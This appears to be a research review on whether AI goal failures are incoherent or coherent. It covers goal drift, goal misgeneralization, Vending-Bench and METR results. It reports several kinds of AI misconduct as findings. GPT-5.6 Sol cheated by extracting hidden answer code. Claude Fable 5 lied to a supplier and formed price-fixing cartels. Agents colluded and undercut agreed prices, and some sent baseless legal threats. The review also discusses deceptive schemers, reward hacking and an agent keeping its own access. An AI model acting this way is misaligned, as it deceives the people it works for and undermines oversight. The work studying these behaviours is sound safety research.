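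RobertM also objects that the paper assumes away deceptive schemers, which behave well under observation so they can pursue a different goal later. Sohl-Dickstein disagrees, because a schemer consistently brings about an outcome that nobody intended, and such failures count as bias. That is true if researchers test the schemer in the situation where it acts on its goal and hold that situation fixed. In all other tests, it makes only the ordinary mistakes of a well-meaning model, so researchers can't learn anything about its plan from its error-incoherence. RobertM also argues that a model with tiny errors, nearly all of them variance, isn't necessarily safe. Sohl-Dickstein expects such a model's unintended goals to vary between copies, but the 99% model in the table has this profile, and all of its errors are the same harmful act.

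The paper itself limits its conclusion in an important way by dividing bias into two parts:

bias = bias_mesa + bias_spec.

The first part, bias_mesa, is the average difference between what the model does and what its training rewarded. The second, bias_spec, is the difference between what the training rewarded and what the developers wanted. Suppose developers want an AI to keep a building at 20 degrees, but they accidentally reward it for 21, and the building averages 22. Each part is 1 degree, so the total bias is 2 degrees and the squared bias is 4. If the variance is 8, the error is 12 and the error-incoherence is 8/12, or 0.67. A more capable system might average 21.1 degrees with a variance of 0.5. Its squared bias is 1.21 and its error-incoherence is 0.29. A perfectly trained system would keep the building at exactly 21 degrees, and its error-incoherence would be 0.

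Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks involved almost no bias_spec, because a benchmark's answer key matches what its makers want. They worry that where the training objective is wrong, bias_spec will dominate as models improve. Their results are therefore no reason to worry less about reward hacking, and they say research on it becomes more important.

Goal misgeneralization is part of bias_mesa, which the researchers expect to shrink as models improve. That is plausible for situations like those in training, but the CoinRun example shows that a model with no training error can still pursue a proxy goal in a new situation.

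### Newer models

Later work on more recent models uses other measures, with mixed results. Graham and colleagues note that even a coherent model may vary its answers when a question is ambiguous or when the model has no preference about the outcome. They therefore wrote 175 short, clear questions with either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer, such as whether someone who has had four beers should drive home. They asked each question 20 times, and another model grouped the replies so that no single agent could sincerely hold answers from different groups at once.

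The 16 standard OpenAI and Anthropic models, among them GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, rarely contradicted themselves. On average they held the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question, and each model gave a single consistent position on between 71% and 94% of the questions. Copies of GPT-4.1 that researchers had fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad example were far less consistent. When asked 20 times who it was, ordinary GPT-4.1 took the same position every time, while a copy trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible identities. This copy had also become worse at school mathematics, which could explain some of its inconsistency, but other copies contradicted themselves without becoming worse at mathematics. Consistency returned to normal in the two cases where the researchers mixed an equal amount of ordinary data into the fine-tuning.

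They also tried to separate the effect of chance from the effect of the input by asking 20 factual questions in three ways, for example neutrally, with the offer of a tip, and with a threat. When a model's answers varied noticeably, most of the variation was among replies to the same wording, and changing the wording added several times less. Most of the inconsistency in these models therefore came from chance rather than a hidden trigger, at least for the cues the researchers tried.

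Agents are less consistent than these short answers suggest. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that larger models are generally safer, more robust and better at judging their own confidence, but often less consistent between runs. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but carry them out in a different order. Their success also varied between runs, and the newest models didn't reliably improve on this in both benchmarks. These findings support the hot mess theory better than the multiple-choice results do. However, a different order may be harmless, for example if an agent files invoices before writing a summary in one run and afterwards in another.

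### Hard tasks and unfamiliar ones

Hägele and colleagues studied long or difficult tasks, which were not necessarily unfamiliar to the models. MMLU dates from 2021, and SWE-bench consists of problems from public software projects, so the models had probably been trained on similar material in pretraining and similar tasks in post-training. A hard chemistry question can closely resemble a model's training data, while an easy request can be out of distribution, like the contractor's notice in the office agent's inbox. The researchers sorted their questions by length of reasoning and did not measure how far each one was from the training data.

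The safety questions describe stranger situations, such as an AI's own disconnection, but models only had to say what they would do. In the toy experiment, the starting points were of the same kind as in training and the runs were shorter than the training examples, so a network could reach unfamiliar situations only through its own accumulated mistakes. Graham and colleagues probably used even more familiar questions. They acknowledge that the cases where they think a model should be consistent are largely the ones post-training covers, which may favor standard models.

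Experiments suggest that unfamiliar inputs could either raise or lower error-incoherence. A model that defaults to equal probabilities for four answer letters would score 0.5 on the Brier version. The robot that reached for a missing bottle would score 0 if it did so in every run, although a score of 0 is supposed to indicate consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

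## Whether agents keep to one purpose over long tasks

An unintended goal is more dangerous the longer an agent keeps to it. Agents now finish tasks that would take a person days, and some of their failures continue in the same direction for weeks of simulated time. This is evidence against the common argument that an agent can't keep to a goal for very long because small errors pile up until it loses track of what it was doing. The argument does fit Hägele and colleagues' finding that errors vary more in runs with more actions.

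### How quickly small errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p. If its errors are independent, it completes t steps without a mistake with probability p^t. Setting this equal to a desired success rate s and taking logarithms gives

t = ln(s) / ln(p).

An agent that is 99% accurate per step therefore has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps (ln(0.5)/ln(0.99)). At 99.9% accuracy, it has a 50% chance of completing about 693. A user who needs a 99% success rate can rely on the second agent for only about 10 steps.

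Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests understate progress. Raising the accuracy of each step from 99% to 99.9% looks minor on a test of single steps, but it makes the longest task the agent can complete ten times as long. The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant during the task and that a single error makes the whole task fail.

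Sinha and colleagues found that models became less accurate as a task went on, even though each step was simple. They gave open models a list of common words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, answering without written reasoning, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. The models could look up numbers and add pairs of them almost perfectly, so most of the difficulty came from keeping track of the total.

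To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers. The more errors they put into the history, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models coped better with long histories that contained no errors, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. One error therefore makes the next more likely, so errors are not independent. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer didn't show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. GPT-5, which also reasons, could add up 2,176 numbers in a single reply with at least 80% success. By the formula, that requires about 99.99% accuracy per step.

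The second assumption is also doubtful because, as Sinha and colleagues note, models may correct their mistakes. The experiment didn't measure how much difference this makes, since its task score counts a run as failed after the first mistake. The difference can be large. An agent that is 99% accurate and repairs nine out of ten errors before they do any harm lasts as long as one that is 99.9% accurate and repairs none.

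These results concern skill more than purpose, because a model that gets the total wrong is still trying to add. An agent can lose its purpose in at least two ways, which *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) calls commitment drift and binding drift. In commitment drift, the goal is missing from the text the agent works from. In binding drift, the goal is still there, but the agent connects it to the wrong object. The office agent would show the first if, after a hundred emails, its text no longer mentioned the invoices, and the second if it carefully filed last month's invoices instead of this week's. Chen and colleagues describe one cause of such losses. Software often condenses an agent's history to save space, and the condensed version can leave out, without warning, something the goal depends on.

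### Breakdowns in a simulated business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested models by having them run a simulated vending machine. An agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, and had to order stock by email, set prices and collect the money. Each job was easy, but a run could last 2,000 messages. Each model had five runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average final net worth was $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But in its worst run, Claude sold nothing and ended with $476. Every model had runs that went badly wrong.

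Most of these breakdowns started with the same mistake. The agent assumed that goods would be there on the morning of the delivery date in the supplier's email, although they could arrive later that day. When it couldn't restock the machine, it treated the delay as a crisis. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, noticed that it was still being charged the daily fee, and reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. In another, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages describing the tools it was going to use without calling them. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and emailed legal threats every day, first giving 30 days' notice and eventually, long after the goods had arrived, one second's.

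These failures only partly support either side of the dispute. The responses differed widely between runs and models, as the hot mess theory predicts. Within a run, though, Haiku stuck to one unintended aim, getting its money back, for weeks. It did this incompetently because it never checked its inventory again. Recovery was rare, but in one run Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up on the business, then noticed the date on an old email, realized that the goods had arrived and started selling again.

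Running out of memory doesn't explain the breakdowns. The agents could see only the latest 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of their history, plus any notes they had made. The day an agent's memory filled up was barely correlated with the day it stopped selling (r = 0.167), and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, a larger memory made the results worse.

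Newer models can run the business for much longer. The successor benchmark, described on Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, lasts a full simulated year and adds suppliers who try to cheat the agent. In a version with competing machines, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The amounts aren't comparable with those from 2025 because the simulations differ. *AutoVend* (2026), a later benchmark of the same kind, notes that final balances also reveal little about why an agent did well or badly.

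The reported failures have also changed. In the competition, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon undercut it. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, by Andon Labs, the company that created the benchmark, reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a competing offer and planned to make a rival depend on it for stock so that it could dictate the rival's prices. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. These agents kept to their assigned purpose of making money but used means that a responsible owner would forbid, so staying on task for longer hasn't made them safe.

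### Goal drift

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied goal drift by trying to talk agents out of their goal, which nobody did in Vending-Bench. The agents managed a simulated stock portfolio with the goal of either maximizing profit or minimizing carbon emissions. They then received news articles and emails from colleagues that argued for the other goal but never ordered them to adopt it. The drift score measures how much this pressure reduces the share of its budget that an agent invests in line with its goal. If the share falls from 80% without pressure to 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

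When the prompt said only that the goal was profit, the four models tested scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Adding that profit was their "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift. In a harder test, the agents had instructions to pursue one goal temporarily and then return to their main one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of trading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its purchases in 240 runs, even after 64 rounds and more than 90,000 tokens, though it sometimes failed to sell a few of the old stocks. Most models were worse at undoing earlier investments than at choosing new ones.

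Arike and colleagues then tested what caused the drift. Replacing the temporary phase with equally long filler text produced much less drift, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense, drift increased with the length of the phase. They conclude that agents tend to continue their earlier pattern of behavior, but call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

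*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea. The researchers repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under pressure alone, these models showed practically no drift over 30 rounds. The researchers then let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 rounds and had a newer model take over its portfolio and history. Some newer models, such as Qwen3-235B, kept drifting. Others recognized the right goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. Some of the remaining drift came from unclear instructions, since GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks it already held.

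In another test, Menon and colleagues waited 15 rounds and then changed the goal in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the history. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing the old goal. With reasoning turned on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched to the new goal.

An agent that tends to continue what its history shows it doing will resist distraction while it pursues the intended goal. But if it acts on an unintended goal for a few steps, those steps become part of the history and may make further steps toward that goal more likely. Menon and colleagues add that agents that resist drift might also resist correction. These experiments can't show how long a goal acquired in training would last, because every goal in them came from the prompt. Learned values seem to matter, since *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value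 Conflict* (2026) lists value alignment among the factors behind drift, along with pressure and accumulated context.

### How long a task agents can finish

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. Task length is the number of hours a human expert would need, so the time horizon reflects how demanding a task is, not how long the agent runs. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The tasks are mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them.

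*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase in a year. If the number of steps grows in proportion to task length, the formula implies that uncorrected errors per step must also fall by a factor of ten each year.

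The exact figures for long tasks are less certain than the trend. When METR (2026) released an enlarged set of tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the times for the rest. METR (2026) also reported in June that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated. It detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Some long runs may therefore show an agent persistently pursuing a good score instead of the task its users intended.

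METR's data also show that whether GPT-5 finishes a task depends much more on the task than on random errors. On tasks of roughly 2 hours and 17 minutes, its time horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every attempt were a coin flip, all six would have the same result on only 2 × (1/2)^6, or about 3%, of tasks, but GPT-5 had uniform results on about two thirds.

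### How much depends on outside checks

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents spent 11 days writing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof, described in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, contains 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines. People occasionally set priorities but wrote none of the mathematics except the one-line statement of the goal. If each theorem had a 0.999 probability of being correct and nobody checked any of them, the chance that all were correct would be less than one in a trillion.

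Checking by computer was necessary, but it wasn't enough. In the first attempts, the agents soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively, although some of their Lean code ended up in the final proof. The project succeeded after Anthropic moved it to a platform with a shared map of how all the theorems depended on each other. An agent could look up what to prove next without remembering the overall plan. The platform also made proofs faster to check and earlier results easier to find, so the map may not be the only reason the project succeeded.

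The agents also checked one another's work. Lean can reject a faulty proof, but an agent could still spend a day trying to prove a false statement. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a day-by-day record, says that other agents usually reviewed each statement before work on it began. On the last day, a reviewer approved a false statement, but another agent found a counterexample before anyone tried to build a proof on it, by calculating a case that the reviewer had only argued about in words.

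Other long projects also had a clear external standard. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes how 16 agents used nearly 2,000 sessions to write a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system, which is a demanding test. Agents do worse when there is no such test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. These tasks are harder to check than proofs, but they also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking.

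Checks on the final result may also catch goal drift too late. According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), drift is hard to catch because it develops gradually through actions that each look plausible, and an agent may have done a lot of work before a check reveals it.

This matters for unintended goals because the support is usually designed for the intended one. If an office agent began trying to keep its access to the firm's accounts, no shared map would list its next steps, and the firm's checks would tend to get in its way. The proof projects therefore overstate how long an agent would keep to a goal of its own. But some unintended goals provide their own feedback. A program that cheats on its tests still gets a pass, a bank balance shows whether a fraud worked, and a login attempt either succeeds or fails. An agent that can save notes can also write down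 a plan and return to it later. The vending agents had little more than this kind of feedback and their notes to keep their businesses going.

### Rare triggers

Even if unintended goals rarely appear and usually fade, a widely used model could have many that last. Suppose a model handles a billion separate contexts a day and one in every ten million produces an unintended goal, which makes 100 such goals a day. If each goal persists through each step with probability q, the expected number of those 100 still active after t steps is 100 × q^t.

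| Chance of surviving each step | Active after 50 steps | Active after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 60.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.999 | 95.1 | 60.6 |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how strongly the result depends on persistence. Raising q from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the number of cases that last 50 steps by more than a hundred, which is the same effect as making the triggers over a hundred times as common. The other inputs will probably grow too. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* predicts that people will use more capable systems more often, with more freedom and less supervision.

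The calculation relies on the same assumptions as the step formula, and the evidence against them mostly makes the result worse. If acting on an aim makes an agent more likely to continue with it, q rises during the run. Differences between cases also increase the number of aims that last. Suppose that 90 of the 100 aims survive each step with probability 0.889 and the other 10 with probability 0.999. The average for the first step is still 0.9, but almost 10 aims now last 50 steps instead of 0.5. But a check that detects and stops the agent's behavior would lower q, possibly by a lot.

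Ordinary testing would probably miss such triggers. A test with 10,000 randomly chosen contexts has about a 0.1% chance of including even one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes a method for predicting behaviors too rare to appear in a test. The researchers estimate the probability that each test prompt produces the behavior, then use the highest of these probabilities to forecast what will happen with far more prompts than they could test. Even if a model never gives a dangerous answer during a test, it may be more likely to give one on some prompts than on others, and the pattern among the riskiest prompts helps predict what it will do at larger scale.

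This approach should work best when risk increases gradually from one prompt to another. If a model behaves normally until it meets one specific combination of circumstances, prompts without that combination may give no warning. A forecast of how often a behavior starts also doesn't predict how long it will continue, so developers would need to let some triggered runs go on in a safe simulation.

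### Failures shared by every copy

Failures can be more dangerous when they happen together, even if the average number per day is the same. All copies of a model have the same weights, so a situation that prompts an unintended aim in one copy will often prompt it in others. If the trigger is a chance combination of details, there may be about 100 cases every day. If the trigger reaches many users at once, as a news event or a widely forwarded email does, there may be 36,500 cases on one day and none for the rest of the year. That many cases at once might overwhelm a firm or government that could handle 100 a day.

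Shared failures also weaken the usual remedy of having several copies check one another. Suppose each copy makes a certain error 1% of the time, and a majority of three decides. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time (3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³). If all three copies fail in the same situations, the majority is wrong 1% of the time, the same as a single copy.

Agents share some weaknesses but not all. GPT-5 repeatedly failed the same tasks, which suggests that copies of a model have many weaknesses in common, and the delivery emails in Vending-Bench misled models from several companies. Yet in the Fermat project, agents running on the same model often caught one another's mistakes. The agent that refuted the false statement on the last day had used a different method from the reviewer who approved it. Giving copies different information and ways of checking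 may therefore help more than adding copies.

Sohl-Dickstein's argument that bad behavior is unlikely to build up into anything large assumes that unintended goals differ between copies of an AI system. If a hundred copies had the same unintended goal, their actions could add up even if they didn't communicate, for example if each weakened a different firm's security in the same way.

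## Skills that survive a change of setting while the intended goal does not

Copies of a model could share an unintended goal because they all learned it in the same training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to demonstrate such goals in experiments. Its agents were small networks that learned simple video games from scratch, and they were far simpler than today's language models. The paper is still the standard illustration of goal misgeneralization, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses one of its games to explain the concept.

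### Coins, corners, keys and gems

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues then moved it to random places. The agent still made its way to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

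During training in a second game, a mouse searched mazes for cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers then moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. Placing the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner during training helped, but the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

A third game rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that concentrated on finding keys did well. The test reversed this ratio. The agent made detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen.

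The researchers also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the line was in the way). Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the designer wanted, since the training didn't indicate whether color or shape mattered.

Langosco and colleagues identify two conditions that goal misgeneralization requires. First, training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that work in new settings. Otherwise it tends to memorize sequences of moves and fails when something changes. Second, the intended goal must have a proxy that stops matching it in the new setting. Most realistic tasks meet both conditions, but that doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn the proxy. The researchers expect agents to learn the proxy when it is simpler to detect than the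 real goal or provides more frequent feedback. For example, when the goal is to open chests, an agent has to collect keys first.

### When a failure counts as goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues formally define goal misgeneralization using Orseau and colleagues' test for telling agents from devices. A policy meets the definition if it earns low reward in the new setting and its trajectories there are, on average, more probable for an agent than for a device.

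The researchers checked the definition in a small grid. One policy kept going to the place where the goal had been in training, and the test gave it a probability of 0.9999 of being an agent, the same as a policy that found the goal wherever it was. Another policy had memorized a route and moved at random when it started somewhere else, and the test gave it a probability of only 0.067. In this grid, the test therefore separated a wrong goal from a lack of skill. The researchers concede that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments, so for the video games they instead proposed a plausible goal for each agent and compared it with what the agent did.

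*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition never specifies what counts as low reward. A more serious gap is that an agent might earn little reward because the intended task has become too hard for it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, therefore also require the system to be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. They count a system as capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a different prompt or brief fine-tuning, can make it do the task well. Its behavior must also fit some other goal and not the intended one. They call this notion of capability provisional and don't require the system to represent a goal internally.

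Suppose a firm starts to receive handwritten invoices that its office agent can't read, and the agent archives them all, which empties the inbox. This could be goal misgeneralization under the first definition, but under the stricter one it is a capability failure, because no small adjustment would enable the agent to file the invoices.

Shah and colleagues' clearest example is an agent that another team had built for a different purpose. In a 3D world full of obstacles, it had to visit colored spheres in an order it didn't know. During training, a partner often visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow. Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with one that always took a wrong order. The agent still followed skillfully and was penalized repeatedly, even though it could observe its own reward. It scored far worse than a policy that moved at random. But when they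 turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. The same agent thus scored lower when it failed competently than when it failed incoherently.

An agent can also create the unfamiliar situation itself when it runs for longer than it did in training. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, agents collected apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. One agent trained on runs of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. In runs of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept gathering shields it no longer needed, so it collected fewer apples. It had never received a reward for picking up a shield. Agents trained on runs of 100 steps had experienced the game without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on runs of 200.

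Their language-model example is less worrying. They gave Gopher, a large model from DeepMind, ten sample dialogues in which the model asked for the values of two unknowns and then evaluated an expression such as x + y − 3. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns well. When there were no unknowns, it still asked a needless question. Told to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering 8. This behavior fits the goal of asking at least one question before answering, but it could equally be a habit copied from the examples, which were in the prompt and had not changed the model's weights.

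A second case is more serious but more doubtful. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It may have learned to be informative even when the information was harmful. However, OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers during training to put helpfulness first. If they preferred such answers, the model was doing what its training rewarded, and the fault lay in the reward. Shah and colleagues leave open which explanation is right.

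### A goal or a reflex

A system that learns to "go right" may have learned a goal, or it may be following a simple rule that happened to work in training. Hadshar (2023) argues in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* that such examples conclusively show only that behavior generalized in an unintended way. Hadshar also notes that every example found by then came from a demonstration and that none had caused harm in the real world.

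CoinRun is especially open to this objection. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) compared a trained agent with a program that chose at random among three ways of moving right. With the coin in random places, the program got it in 55.50% of levels and the trained agent in 59.13%. The researchers think the agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lay in view behind it. The comparison shows that a mindless rule can score nearly as well as the trained agent. The agent may still be more skilled, since the comparison measured how often each got the coin, not how often each reached the end of the level.

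The coin had always been next to a wall in training, so Langosco and colleagues tested whether their agent had learned to reach the wall. They made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent went through and continued right.

The training method used an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The actor learns from the critic's estimates. The critic gave its highest estimates for positions just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference to them. The actor and critic had therefore learned different proxies, and neither had learned to value the coin.

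This experiment is good evidence that the agent was not trying to reach the wall, but it also makes the reflex explanation more plausible. An agent that wanted to be in a particular place would stop there or turn back after passing it, whereas going right has no endpoint. The best evidence for a goal is that the agent jumped gaps and dodged enemies to keep going. But the test levels had the same kinds of obstacle as the training levels, so they couldn't show whether the agent would find a way around a new kind.

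The maze results are harder to explain as a reflex, because reaching the corner takes a different route each time, often including moves away from it. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese anywhere in a 5 × 5 region at the top right. They used about 5,000 new mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the corner diverged at some point. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so it had learned something about the intended goal as well as the proxy.

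The agent's choice between the two depended on the maze. Three distances, including the one from the fork to the cheese, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would go to the cheese. The agent was more likely to pursue cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for the length of the path.

Mini and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the network. About halfway through, the network holds 128 grids of numbers, called channels, and 11 of them tracked the position of the cheese. When the researchers replaced these 11 with values from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the agent's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases. Values from a different maze with the cheese in the same place changed it in 11%. Setting one number out of 32,768 to a high value was often enough to send the agent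 towards a chosen spot. But this worked less well for spots far from the agent's usual route to the corner, and moving the actual cheese was more effective, so the network probably had other ways of tracking the cheese.

These results count against the view that the agent acts purely by reflex. If researchers can change its destination without impairing its ability to find a route, the network must represent the two at least partly separately, as one would expect of a system with a goal. The results also count against a single fixed goal, since several influences affect where the agent heads, and which one dominates depends partly on its surroundings. Such an agent can act competently at each moment and still switch targets when what it sees changes.

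*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found something similar in a language model that moved through a grid toward a target. The researchers could decode a rough map of the agent's and target's positions from the model's internal activity, and the model's actions were broadly consistent with that map. The model had been given this target, so the study shows that a language model can represent a destination internally, but not that it would keep pursuing a wrong one.

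### When the proxy wins

If training can't distinguish between two goals, it may produce an agent with either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version of this but doesn't show how often it happens. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) asked how much evidence against a proxy goal an agent needs to see in training.

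They call a level "distinguishing" if pursuing the proxy there can mean sacrificing the real goal. Let α be the share of such levels in training, and suppose that the score on each level lies between 0 and 1. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so

average loss ≤ (1 − α) × 0 + α × 1 = α.

Training rarely finds the best possible policy. If it can stop at any policy whose average score is within ε of the best, it can stop at the proxy policy whenever α ≤ ε. For example, if the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes (α = 0.01), a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that allows a loss of 0.02 (ε = 0.02) could stop there.

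The researchers then varied α in three small grid games. With standard training, agents pursued the proxy in two of the games until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the total. In the third, where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1% was enough to prevent this. In CoinRun, 2% was enough, so the threshold varies between environments. Below the threshold, the agents still scored highly on the proxy, so they had kept their skills.

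One remedy is to show the agent the rare levels more often. The researchers used a second program to select levels where the agent had high regret, the difference between the best possible score and the agent's own. A mouse that always goes to the corner has high regret in every maze where the cheese is elsewhere and can be reached, so the program keeps selecting those mazes. They also proved that if training brings the worst-case regret to within ε of the lowest possible value, the agent's average score will be within ε of the best for any mix of the available levels.

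The results depended on how well the program could find and recognize useful levels. When the cheese was away from the corner in 1% of mazes, every version of the method prevented the failure. Given the best possible score for each level, the most flexible version worked in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the intended goal from an unintended one. When it had to estimate that score from experience, it did worse than standard training in the game with keys and chests. The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the unusual levels, which may be hardest to ensure where designers have thought least about what they want.

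More varied training data is the simpler remedy, but it only helps if the right feature varies. CoinRun's levels already differed in layout and enemies, but agents still ignored the coin. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with coins scattered over only the rightmost fifth of each level, the agents learned to find coins anywhere.

Outside a game, developers may not know which feature to vary during training. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a user's meetings with friends, nearly always in restaurants. When the pandemic comes, it keeps booking tables and tries to talk the user out of a video call. There was never a pandemic during its training, and many other conditions that nobody would think to list also stayed constant.

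### Which proxy an agent learns

When several goals fit the training equally well, chance can determine which one an agent learns. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, reran the yellow-gem experiment with over 1,000 agents. They found that the original software shrank the image before the agent received it, which made lines disappear about half the time and gems only about 20% of the time. After fixing this, they found that most agents still preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But when the researchers made the line green, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem.

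Screens produce yellow by mixing red and green, which an agent receives as separate channels. Some agents had learned to find the yellow line mainly through the red channel and others through the green one. What looked like a preference for shape could therefore be a preference for green. An agent's choice between a red and a green line explained about 56% of the variation in its choice between the red line and the yellow gem, so color channels accounted for a large part of the apparent shape preference, but not all of it.

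The agents differed only in their random seed, which set their starting weights and the levels they trained on. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. This variation appeared only when the researchers repeated the training, whereas Hägele and colleagues measured randomness by running one model many times. Each agent here could still be consistent in what it pursued. If a developer trained one large model and ran millions of copies, they would all have whatever goal that one training run happened to produce.

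Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether agents act erratically or coherently outside their training. They trained 108 agents to navigate mazes to an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them on a second object. After training, they put each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects. Some of the objects had a color or shape that had never appeared in training. The agents had never faced two objects at once, so their training did not determine which one they should choose.

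To measure consistency, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, with

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A)).

If the agent picks A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time, the formula requires it to pick A over C about 88% of the time. An agent with circular preferences would not fit the formula. The researchers calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The agents had mostly consistent preferences about situations they had never trained on.

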